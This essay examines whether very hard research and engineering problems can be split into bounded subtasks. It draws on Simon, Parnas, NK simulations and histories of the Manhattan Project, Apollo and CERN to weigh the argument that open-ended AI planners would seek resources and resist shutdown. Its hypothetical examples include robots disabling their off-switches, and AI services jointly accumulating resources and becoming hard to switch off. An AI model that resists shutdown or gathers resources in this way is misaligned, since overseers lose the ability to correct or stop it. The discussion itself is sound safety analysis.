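# Dividing Hard Research and Engineering into Bounded Subtasks: What Human Organizations Show

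## What is the dispute about?

Decomposition means splitting a problem into subtasks whose results combine into a solution. Human science and engineering depend on it. No single person could design an airliner, so companies divide the work among thousands of people who each do a limited job, and other people fit the results together.

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what this record implies for AI systems. Some hold that a system able to solve very hard problems will have to make plans that cover the whole world, and that such a planner is dangerous almost whatever its goal. Others answer that people have long solved very hard problems with plans that covered little more than their own jobs, and that AI systems could work the same way. If the second group is right, people could use AI to develop new medicines and materials without building such a planner.

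### The worry about planners

The argument for danger starts from the idea that a hard problem is one nobody has a recipe for, so whoever solves it has to think up possible courses of action, predict where each would lead and keep the promising ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly this skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Nate Soares, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, connects the same skill to engineering in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. The AI systems of the time were poor at long tasks such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and they also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting anything. Soares regards the link between ability at long tasks and wanting as close to a tautology.

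The argument depends on how widely a planner searches. Open-ended plan search means looking for courses of action toward a goal with no fixed limit on which means, or which parts of the world, are considered. A chess program that examines only legal moves does not do this, however many it examines, because its programmers fixed the available means in advance.

A chess-playing robot shows what a search of that kind might turn up. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with this example and later condensed it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The robot's goal is to play good chess. If somebody turns it off, it can't play, so it has a reason to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors,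 so it has a reason to acquire more of both. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* (Future of Life Institute) repeats a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent for coffee disables its own off-switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Neither robot has survival or wealth among its goals. These things come up in the search because they help, and they would help with nearly any other goal too. A step of this sort, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, is an instrumental strategy. Bostrom's name for the general pattern is the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

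- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals from changing
- becoming more intelligent
- improving one's technology
- acquiring resources

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that the thesis is asymmetrical, because Bostrom urges humility about what goals a superintelligent machine would have but not about the means it would use.

The argument is that hard goals call for a search over plans, and a wide enough search finds instrumental strategies. A system able to solve hard problems may therefore seek resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody gave it either aim.

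The argument does not depend on the machine having feelings. Omohundro wrote of "drives", but he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner tug, and notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to. The vocabulary still draws objections. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, responds to the version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blogger grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

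Bostrom also attaches conditions to his claims. His case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent with reliable expert advice available may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His case for unlimited resource gathering is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes expansion easy. An agent without that technology, or one among competitors of similar power, may find that more resources are not worth what it takes to get them. Both he and Omohundro reason from what would serve a goal, without tests on actual machines. Their argument gives reason to expect instrumental strategies from an open-ended planner. The reply based on human organizations addresses a separate question, whether a system must be such a planner to solve hard problems.

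### The reply from human organizations

An engineer designing the cooling passages inside a turbine blade starts from a gas temperature, a rotor speed and a weight limit that other people have set, and hands over a drawing with an estimate of how long the blade will last. A crystallographer works out how the atoms sit in a protein and passes the coordinates to chemists looking for a drug. Both contribute to results far beyond their own abilities without having to ask how the company could gain influence over its suppliers, or what would happen to the project if somebody closed the laboratory.

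Each engineer does a bounded subtask, which is a task with a stated output, limited time and resources, and no requirement to consider effects outside its scope. The temperature, speed and weight limit form an interface, the set of things that must be agreed between two parts so that people can work on each without knowing how the other works inside. How long an engineer can work alone depends on coupling, the degree to which the best choice in one part depends on choices made in another. If a better blade alloy allows hotter gas, and hotter gas changes which alloy is best, the blade and combustor teams will have to talk every week. Integration is the work of combining the parts and resolving the conflicts that appear only then.

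The best-known case for applying this to AI is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposes that we picture advanced AI as a growing stock of services rather than as one mind with a goal. Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program, and says that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. The forum LessWrong makes these limits part of its definition of an AI service, and contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals and has no finishing date.

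Drexler calls it a truism that organizations achieve what no individual could, and that they do so by giving different people different work. He cites Adam Smith on pin-making, and thinks there would be very little benefit in merging the daily work of organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and the people who deal with customers, because knowledge and information cluster by field. Even the managers who coordinate these fields, in building and running a chemical plant for example, need only a limited part of what the specialists know. He says AI research also divides this way. Developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips are, in his view, loosely coupled tasks, and none of them requires competence at everything. These passages are short and rest on familiar examples. Drexler does not examine who made which decisions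 in a particular plant or project, and the strength of his analogy depends a good deal on what such an examination would find.

His definition limits the system's task but not its knowledge. His favourite example is translation. Knowing history, psychology and chemistry helps a translator, and an ideal translation system would draw on all of them at a superhuman level, but its task would still be to take in one text and produce another. The definition also allows agents. In a talk with the same title the year before, Drexler (2018) said that many useful services, including self-driving cars, would be agents with bounded tasks and goals.

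A goal can be small without being bounded, though. Drexler himself recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom gives a similar case in a footnote. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, then uses further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action looks better.

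That last condition does not hold for a service as Drexler defines it, because the service has a budget and a deadline, and an extra check uses up some of both. He argues that in a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing longer-term advantages only wastes resources. Developers who optimise a system for such a task would tend to train the waste out of it. Bostrom's paper gives no reason to reject this. His paperclip maker has a modest target but no limit on how it may pursue it, whereas a bounded subtask does limit the means. The two accounts are therefore compatible as far as they go, and the remaining disagreement is about whether very hard problems can be divided into subtasks with such limits.

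### Four claims inside the reply

"Organizations do it, so AI systems could do it safely" sounds like a single thought. It contains at least four:

1. The work splits. Some division of the problem into subtasks exists, and the results add up to a solution.
2. Each part is bounded. Every subtask has a stated output and limits on time, resources and scope.
3. Bounded work can find the division. Nobody has to search open-endedly in order to discover what the subtasks are.
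4. The whole is safe. A system that does the work in this way will not seek resources or resist shutdown, even if no single part would.

Writers on both sides tend to shift from one of these to another. The human record bears most directly on whether the work can be split, since every finished aircraft proves that some division of labour was good enough. But the finished aircraft reflects that division only as it stood after years of revision, and we learn much less from it about what it took to get there. Drexler thinks the managing tasks are bounded too (asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, checking quality), and for high-level plans he would have AI systems present options to human decision makers. That leaves open whether some part of the arrangement, human or machine, must still do an open-ended search. Drexler does not promise that the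 whole would be safe in every case. He expects that organizations using AI services would naturally pursue the advantages that the services themselves have no reason to pursue, and he devotes a section of his report to the risks of his own model.

Suppose a company wants a new battery for electric lorries that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as its present model. The work divides in an obvious way. One group develops the positive electrode, another the negative electrode, a third the electrolyte (the material that carries ions between the two), and others the casing, cooling and charging software. The groups agree on a voltage range, a thickness and an operating temperature, then start work.

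Whether each part is bounded depends on how the assignment is written. "Test these two hundred liquids at the new voltage and report in six weeks" is a bounded subtask. "Find an electrolyte that lasts ten years beside the new electrode" also has a stated output, but nobody knows whether such an electrolyte exists. A chemist who fails with liquids will want to try solids, then a protective coating on the electrode, then a different electrode, even though the electrode was supposed to be another group's responsibility. The company can set a deadline, but that would end the work whether or not the chemist had found an electrolyte.

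The company also inherited its list of groups from decades of earlier batteries. A solid electrolyte changes that list, because the solid also keeps the electrodes apart, which used to require a separate film, and the casing may now have to hold the cells under pressure. Someone had to notice that the old boundaries between groups no longer fitted. Someone might also have asked whether the lorries needed a better battery at all, when they could swap empty packs for full ones at depots or draw power from overhead wires. A person can ask such questions within a fixed budget and a fixed set of options, or can consider any way of moving freight. The existence of departments in battery companies doesn't show which approach a breakthrough requires.

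Even if every group meets its specification, the battery pack can still overheat, because heat that was harmless in a single test cell builds up when several hundred cells sit side by side. Engineers know a good deal about looking for this kind of integration failure. The worry about instrumental strategies is different. If AI services did all this work, with one buying lithium, another booking computing time and a third deciding which services to keep running, together they might accumulate resources and become very hard to switch off, even though no single service had that as its task. Testing the parts one at a time could miss both problems.

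## What makes a problem easy or hard to split?

The groups in the battery company can work apart for weeks because most changes to one part have little effect on the others. A chemist who swaps one solvent for another changes the electrolyte a great deal, the surface of the electrodes somewhat, and the charging software hardly at all. If every change affected the whole battery equally, dividing the work would save very little.

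### Weak links between parts

Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and early AI programs, named this pattern and developed a theory of it in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He was looking for features that firms, organisms and physical systems share. He calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part.

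His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by the overall temperature of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

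A team whose part resembles such a room can ignore the other teams for a while, and when it needs to know about them, a summary is enough. For example, the gas temperature is enough of a summary for an engineer cooling a turbine blade.

Simon thinks many real systems are nearly decomposable, though he concedes that very few conceivable systems are. His reasons are that forces inside molecules are stronger than forces between them, and that people in one department deal mostly with each other. A commentary with the same title as his paper, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy. In the commentator's view, Simon only hopes that these matter less.

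### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for building in parts is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers often interrupt them by phone. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on.

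Let the chance of a call be 1 in 100 each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs ten in a row, which he manages about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but he must do it 111 times per watch: 100 small units, 10 larger ones and the final assembly. Simon combines three ratios:

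- Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus.
- Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5).
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounds to four thousand.

That figure is about twice too high because Simon's calculation counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when nine attempts in ten reach the full ten parts. If we count every part that either man starts to add, Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Hora's advantage is still large, but it depends on how often the telephone interrupts them. With one call per 1,000 parts, Tempus does only about one and a half times as much work as Hora.

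Simon applies the same idea to problem solving, where recognizable progress plays the role of the stable unit. A burglar trying combinations blindly on a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar would need only about 500, or 50 per dial. The clicks make the problem divisible because they let the burglar judge each dial without knowing the other nine. Similarly, to work on the electrolyte separately, a battery chemist needs a test on the electrolyte alone that predicts how it will perform in the finished pack.

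The parable, though, begins after Hora has a design in which ten parts hold together by themselves, and Simon's count leaves out the work of inventing that design.

### Two ways to divide one program

People can divide the work on the same product well or badly. David Parnas (1972) showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* with a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. From "deep sea fishing" it also produces "sea fishing deep" and "fishing deep sea", so a reader can look up the line under any of its words.

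Parnas's first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifted lines, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them. A fifth runs the other four in turn. He expected most programmers to divide the job this way. But the modules work directly on the stored text, so their programmers must all know how the characters are packed in memory and where each line begins.

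The second division gives storage its own module. Other modules get a character by calling a function with the line, word and character numbers, so their programmers don't need to know how the storage works. The shifting module offers similar functions, which work the same way whether it stores the shifted lines or computes them on demand. Parnas calls this principle information hiding. Each module contains a design decision that the programmers of other modules don't need to know. He lists five decisions that somebody might well want to change.

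| Decision that changes | Modules affected when the split follows the order of processing | Modules affected when the split hides decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of shifts instead of the shifted lines | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting |
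| Sorting everything once, before printing | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

Both divisions work, and the two finished programs could even be identical, but the first makes the groups depend more on each other. They must design the memory tables together, and those tables affect how efficiently every module runs. Under the second division, the groups agree on the names of some functions and the types of data these accept, which is much quicker, so separate work can start earlier. Parnas therefore advises designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. Splitting a program by order of processing tends to leave such decisions in the interface, so changing one affects every group.

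The index program is a small example that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and Parnas says his judgment of which version is easier to understand is subjective. His version also runs more slowly because it constantly switches between modules, unless programmers have special tools for joining them.

He also found a mistake in his own design. His definition of the shifting module unnecessarily specified the order in which the shifted lines come out. This ruled out a version that produces them in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the sorting module with nothing to do. He was an expert on interfaces and the program was tiny, yet he noticed the mistake only in hindsight. Designers have to guess which decisions will change before they can hide them.

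### What coupling does to the search

Suppose a design consists of twenty yes-or-no choices. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible designs, and a designer who knows nothing about how the choices interact must evaluate all of them to be sure of finding the best one.

Now suppose that two of the choices form an interface between two halves of nine choices each. Once somebody sets the interface, nothing in one half affects what is best in the other. Each half has 2⁹ = 512 versions, so two teams can find the best halves for a given interface in 512 + 512 = 1,024 evaluations. Without that independence, they would have to try all 512 × 512 pairings. Trying all four possible settings of the interface takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 evaluations, which is 256 times fewer than before.

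If a manager fixed the interface at the outset, the teams would need even fewer evaluations: 1,024. But they would find the best design only if the manager had chosen the right interface, and a random choice has a one in four chance of being right. Neither team would notice a wrong choice, because each would still find the best half for the interface it was given.

If ten of the twenty choices belong to the interface, each half has five choices left, or 32 versions. The teams then need 64 evaluations per interface, but there are 1,024 interfaces to try.

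| Choices in the interface | Choices in each half | Possible interfaces | Evaluations per interface | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,024 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 18 | 1 | 262,144 | 4 | 1,048,576 |

As coupling increases, the teams have less work and the manager has more. With the ten-choice interface, each team has 32 versions to check instead of 512, but most of the work is now in choosing the interface, and a manager who fixes it by a blind guess has one chance in 1,024 of being right. Somebody who watched only the teams would therefore wrongly conclude that this interface made the problem easier.

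The manager's search is still not open-ended, because like the chess program's it never leaves a fixed list.

The example also assumes that the manager knows which choices form the interface. There are 190 ways to pick two choices out of twenty, and 24,310 ways to divide the other eighteen into equal halves, which gives about 4.6 million possible divisions, more than four times the number of designs. Designers wouldn't check them one by one, because trying changes in pairs shows which choices interact and earlier products give strong hints, but they can still get the division wrong.

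### Cutting too finely

Researchers use the NK model to study what happens when a problem is divided wrongly. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the model to study evolution, and the management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied it to firms in 1997. In the model, a design consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes an amount to the design's score that depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. A computer draws these amounts at random, and the score is their average.

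When K is zero, anyone can reach the best design by improving one choice at a time. As K grows, the search becomes rugged, with many local peaks. A local peak is a design that no single change improves, even though better designs exist. It can arise with only two yes-or-no choices. Suppose that two noes score 0.6, two yeses score 0.9 and a mixture scores 0.3. A designer who starts with two noes and accepts only single changes that raise the score will stay there, because changing either choice lowers the score to 0.3.

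Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a version of this model to study what happens when designers misjudge how many parts a design has. Their designs had 30 choices in five true groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. Simulated firms divided the choices into one to 30 modules. In each period, every module tried reversing one of its choices, picked at random, and kept the change if its own score rose.

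After 100 periods, firms with the correct five modules scored 0.680 on average. Firms that kept everything in one module scored 0.663, while firms with 30 modules moved between 0.565 and 0.575. Small errors did little harm, and firms with three or six modules did about as well as those with five.

The single-module firms were slow because they tried one change per period, while five-module firms tried five. But they judged every change by its effect on the whole design, and by the thousandth period they had reached 0.685. The 30-module firms hardly improved after the tenth period, and their results went up and down instead. To see how this can happen, suppose two teams each control one yes-or-no choice, and the choices score well when they differ and badly when they match. If both are set to no, each team works out that switching to yes would help, so both switch and the choices match again.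 Next period both switch back. Intel's engineers had a similar but messier problem with the Itanium chip, where speeding up one module disrupted others.

Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the true structure should lean toward too few modules. When firms could only copy whole modules from one another, cutting too finely did less harm than cutting too coarsely, but when firms both copied and searched, cutting too finely was again worse. In the runs with both processes, the harm was 0.0059 for each module too few and 0.0075 for each module too many, a modest difference. Much of the gap between the extremes arises because, when the true number is five, a designer can go only four too low but 25 too high.

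The simulation also differs from real organizations in that its teams never talk to each other and its divided firms accept changes without first testing them on the whole design.

### The price of talking, and of silence

Talking takes time, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the group. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, popularized the calculation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a group of n people must coordinate with everyone else, the group has n(n − 1)/2 links, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and each link joins two people. Ten people have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950, so ten times the staff brings 110 times the links.

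If the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and one member of each team speaks for it, there are 450 links inside the teams and 45 between the speakers. The total, 495, is a tenth of what it was before. This arrangement works only if the teams' tasks are nearly decomposable, meaning that the 45 links between speakers can carry everything one team needs to know about another.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved how hard it can be to plan for groups that can't talk much while they work. They considered agents that share a goal but each see only part of the situation, such as robots playing football with limited communication. A plan gives each agent a rule for what to do after anything it might have observed. They studied how the time needed to find the plan with the best expected result over a limited number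 of steps grows as problems get bigger.

When a single agent sees everything, the time needed to solve the problem grows only as some power of the problem's size. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and regard it as manageable. When a single agent sees only part of the situation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most experts believe is much harder. When two or more agents see different things, it is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for NEXP-complete problems, whereas they only suspect this for many famous hard problems.

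The result holds even when the two agents' combined observations would reveal the complete situation. Planning is hard because each agent must act on its own observations alone.

The proof starts from a puzzle about covering a huge square board with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Bernstein and colleagues turn it into a task for two agents. Each receives one location on the board and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their tiles for neighbouring squares break the rules. They can be sure of losing no points only if they agree in advance on a legal tiling of the entire board. Twenty binary digits can specify a board a million squares wide, so a problem with a very short description can require a plan that covers a trillion squares.

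This result concerns finding the best possible plan in the worst case, whereas a company needs a good plan for the case it actually has. Accepting a slightly worse plan does not always make the problem easier. Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is also NEXP-hard. Communication helps more. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that is tractable when agents share what they know at every step, even if the information arrives one step late.

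Even a single planner who knew all the rules and wrote the instructions for both agents would face the same computation, because the instructions must cover everything that either agent might see. So no general method can quickly produce the best separate instructions for every goal and every division of information. Groups whose members work well apart have to rely on frequent contact or on a favourable feature of their particular problem, such as weak coupling.

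### When nobody knows the parts yet

Every model so far starts with a list of watch parts, dials, design choices or possible situations. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) examined problems that have no such list. Liu (1996) draws three features of these problems from Simon's work: they have no definite test for a proposed solution, no clear boundary around the relevant information, and no set of legal moves. In Simon's example, an architect starting to design a house has no specific test that the finished design must pass, and a list of the possibilities would have to include every kind of structure the architect might consider. In *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, Pirolli (1992) counts finding and reformulating the goals and constraints as part of a designer's work.

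Suppose the architect gives the structure of the house to one engineer and the heating to another. The heating engineer suggests large south-facing windows and a thick concrete floor to let in and store the sun's warmth, which would allow a smaller boiler. The floor is heavy, so the structural engineer has to redo the foundations, and the windows take up a wall that was supposed to hold up the roof. The client then sees a sketch, loves the light and asks for the kitchen on that side. The windows are now part of the interface between structure, heating and layout. The architect couldn't have included them in that interface at the start, because nobody had yet thought of using them to heat the house.

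Simon nevertheless thought that ordinary problem solving could handle such cases. He considered the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems vague and fluid. In his view, any problem will look ill structured to a solver that takes one step at a time and draws on a very large memory of possibly relevant information. He saw no reason why AI systems would need unknown techniques to solve such problems. Critics reply that designing a bridge differs in kind from solving an arithmetic puzzle because only the puzzle comes with a complete set of permitted operations. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, a review of more than 40 years of later research, supports Simon's claim that the same principles apply to all problems, but adds that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

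If Simon is right, finding a good division is the same kind of work as solving the parts, which supports the view that bounded AI systems could find one. His argument doesn't establish how broad the search for a division must be. A solver with a very large memory might retrieve almost anything from it, and the windows came from outside the structural engineer's assignment. But the plot of land, the architect's fee and the building code limited the search long before anyone knew where the walls would go.

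## Who held the whole picture in large scientific and engineering projects?

The history of large projects gives some idea of how widely people have had to search for a workable division of labor. The atomic bomb project, the moon landings, the particle experiments at CERN and two very large efforts in mathematics differed in who chose the division, who understood the whole, how narrow the individual jobs were, and who changed the division when it failed. All of these projects succeeded, or nearly so, which is partly why people have studied them. They show what a way of organizing can achieve, but provide little evidence of how often it fails.

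### The Manhattan Project

The Nuclear Museum describes General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American atomic bomb project from 1942, as the only person who knew about all of it. Groves divided up the knowledge as well as the work, a policy historians call compartmentalization. According to the museum, workers learned only what they needed to know, could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and could not travel between sites without Groves's permission.

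General Leslie Groves had to learn the whole picture of the Manhattan Project from other people. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), he recalls that he knew nothing about nuclear reactors when he took the job, and that the people informing him were still learning themselves. Committees of scientists had a large say in dividing the problem. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman describes attending one as a graduate student. Its members compared ways of separating uranium-235, the explosive kind, from uranium-238, and rejected the method his own group was developing. Groves saw the whole project as an organizer. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the general considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical components.

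J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, wanted his staff to know more. A security history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the laboratory's weekly colloquium as an integrating force. Groves complained that the speakers discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the talks were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade staff to discuss production schedules or the engineering details at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, although Los Alamos needed this information.

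Feynman believed that this secrecy could have blown up the Oak Ridge plant. Army officers knew that a bomb would take about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and they saw no danger because the plant would never hold that much. They didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a deadly reaction in a solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem when he visited, over the army's objections, and saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant. Feynman visited later and found that Segrè had noticed the boxes stored in one room but missed those on the other side of the wall.

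Because neutrons pass through walls, a physicist had to treat two adjoining storerooms at Oak Ridge as one, though a storekeeper would see them as separate. The army wanted Feynman to hand over safety rules without explaining them. The rules were simple (keep the boxes apart, put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons), but he insisted that people could not follow them without understanding the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning its plants.

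Feynman's best-known evidence against compartmentalization comes from the Los Alamos computing group, which calculated how much energy a bomb would release. But in the group's first trial, very narrow jobs worked better. Before its IBM punched-card machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure with a room of women using mechanical calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added and another only cubed, and they passed cards to each other. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the machines' predicted speed until the women got tired.

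The young soldiers who ran the IBM machines had been punching in numbers without knowing what they meant, and had completed three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of their work. The group then solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credits the explanation, but his account contains other causes. The previous supervisor had been neglecting the group to play with the machines, and the group also began running two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours.

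The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Feynman recalls a colleague saying the group solved nearly two problems a month, which would be about six times the old rate. Templeton, writing for the Los Alamos laboratory, says the time per calculation fell from three months to under three weeks, which is at least four times as fast.

The soldiers' method for correcting errors is better evidence that understanding mattered. An error on one card affected only the nearby cards in the next cycle, then spread a little further with each cycle. The soldiers ran a separate deck of about ten cards covering the damaged region. This small deck went through the machines faster than the full deck of 50, so they could correct the error and put the repaired cards back without stopping or restarting the main calculation. Someone who knew only how to punch the cards would have had trouble inventing this method,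 because it depends on how the numbers affect each other.

In 1944, Los Alamos had to change how it divided the work on the bomb. It had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, but Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor emitted so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would fizzle. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and created new divisions for the explosives and for the physics of the device. Measuring the neutrons was a bounded subtask, but deciding what the result meant for everyone else's job required somebody with a view of the whole laboratory and authority over it.

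Oppenheimer also suggested to Groves a better way to connect the Oak Ridge plants. Thermal diffusion, one method of enriching uranium, was too weak to produce bomb material by itself, but its product could feed the other plants. The competing methods became successive stages of one process.

### Apollo

About 400,000 people worked on NASA's moon programme at its peak, most of them for contractors. The choice of route did the most to determine how the work was divided. Sending one large spacecraft to land on the Moon and return would have required an enormous rocket. Everything could be smaller if the main spacecraft stayed in lunar orbit while a light vehicle took two astronauts down and back. NASA chose this plan in 1962, after a long campaign by John Houbolt, an engineer who wasn't responsible for the decision.

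North American Aviation had already won the contract for the main spacecraft. The new route added a lunar lander, which Grumman won the contract to build. It also created a new interface, because the two vehicles now had to dock in orbit around the Moon. This division came from reconsidering how to travel, and nobody could have found it by rearranging the existing contracts.

NASA coordinated the contractors through systems engineering, which means turning a project's goal into requirements for its parts and tracking how a change in one part affects the others. Stephen Johnson's history *The Secret of Apollo* (2002) traces these methods to the American missile programmes of the 1950s, where rockets often failed because parts that worked alone did not work together. George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in 1963, brought in the air force general Samuel Phillips from the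 Minuteman missile programme to direct Apollo.

Two procedures let thousands of people work separately and gave a small number of people the job of looking across the whole design. An interface control document recorded what the builders on each side of a boundary had agreed, such as bolt positions, voltages and loads. Under configuration management, engineers fixed a design at a certain stage, after which nobody could change it until a board had considered the effects on cost, schedule and other parts.

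George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, described his change board in NASA's collection *What Made Apollo a Success?* (1971). The board brought together the heads of engineering, flight operations and the astronaut office with the contractors' managers. In the two years before the first landing, it considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. Low also stressed keeping interfaces small. Only about a hundred wires joined the spacecraft to the Saturn rocket, so one person could understand the connection and predict the effects of a change on either side. That person needed to know what the wires carried, but did not need to know much about the machinery at either end. This is near decomposability in Simon's sense, but the engineers achieved it deliberately. For example, they had each stage supply its own electrical power so that none had to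 cross the boundary.

The procedures could still fail. Apollo 13's oxygen tanks had safety switches designed for the spacecraft's 28 volts. In 1965, North American changed the specification because the launch site would supply 65 volts during ground tests. The tank's manufacturer did not replace the switches, and reviewers at all three organizations missed the mismatch because nobody compared the voltage in the specification with the switches' rating. During a test before the launch in 1970, the switches failed to turn off the heaters in one tank. The heat damaged the insulation on the tank's wiring, and the tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

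### Particle physics at CERN

Groves and Phillips could give orders, but the physicists who run the large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, mostly have to persuade each other because they work for universities and institutes in dozens of countries. Two of these collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, each have their own detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* describes ATLAS as governed by consensus. Its head is called the spokesperson, and Fabiola Gianotti, who held the post from 2009 to 2013, represented the collaboration but did not command it.

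Part of the split follows from the physics. A particle leaving a collision first crosses devices that record its path, then denser ones that absorb it and measure its energy. Muons pass through both, so another set of detectors sits outside both. Different institutes can build the layers once they agree on sizes, signals and timing. Physicists could still disagree about the overall design, and ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups with competing plans.

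In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared physicists at CERN, whom she had observed for years, with molecular biologists. In the biology laboratories, individual researchers had their own projects and were responsible for their own results. In the physics experiments, she found, knowledge was largely produced by the collaboration rather than by individuals. Physicists kept each other informed through constant meetings and status reports, and knowledge of the whole experiment existed in these exchanges more than in any one person's head.

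ATLAS and CMS published a joint paper with 5154 authors in 2015. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) reports that only nine of the paper's 33 pages describe the experiment and data, while the rest list the contributors. Both teams name everyone because they see no fair way to split the credit. If every pair of authors had to coordinate directly, Brooks's formula would give over 13 million links.

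The paper gives the mass of the Higgs boson to within 0.25%. To produce such a figure, some physicists calibrate the energy measurements, others estimate how often unrelated collisions look like the signal, and others combine the results. Each group passes on a number and an estimate of its uncertainty. The estimate lets others use the number without repeating the work behind it, but if the calibration group has underestimated its uncertainty, the groups that rely on its work may have no way to tell.

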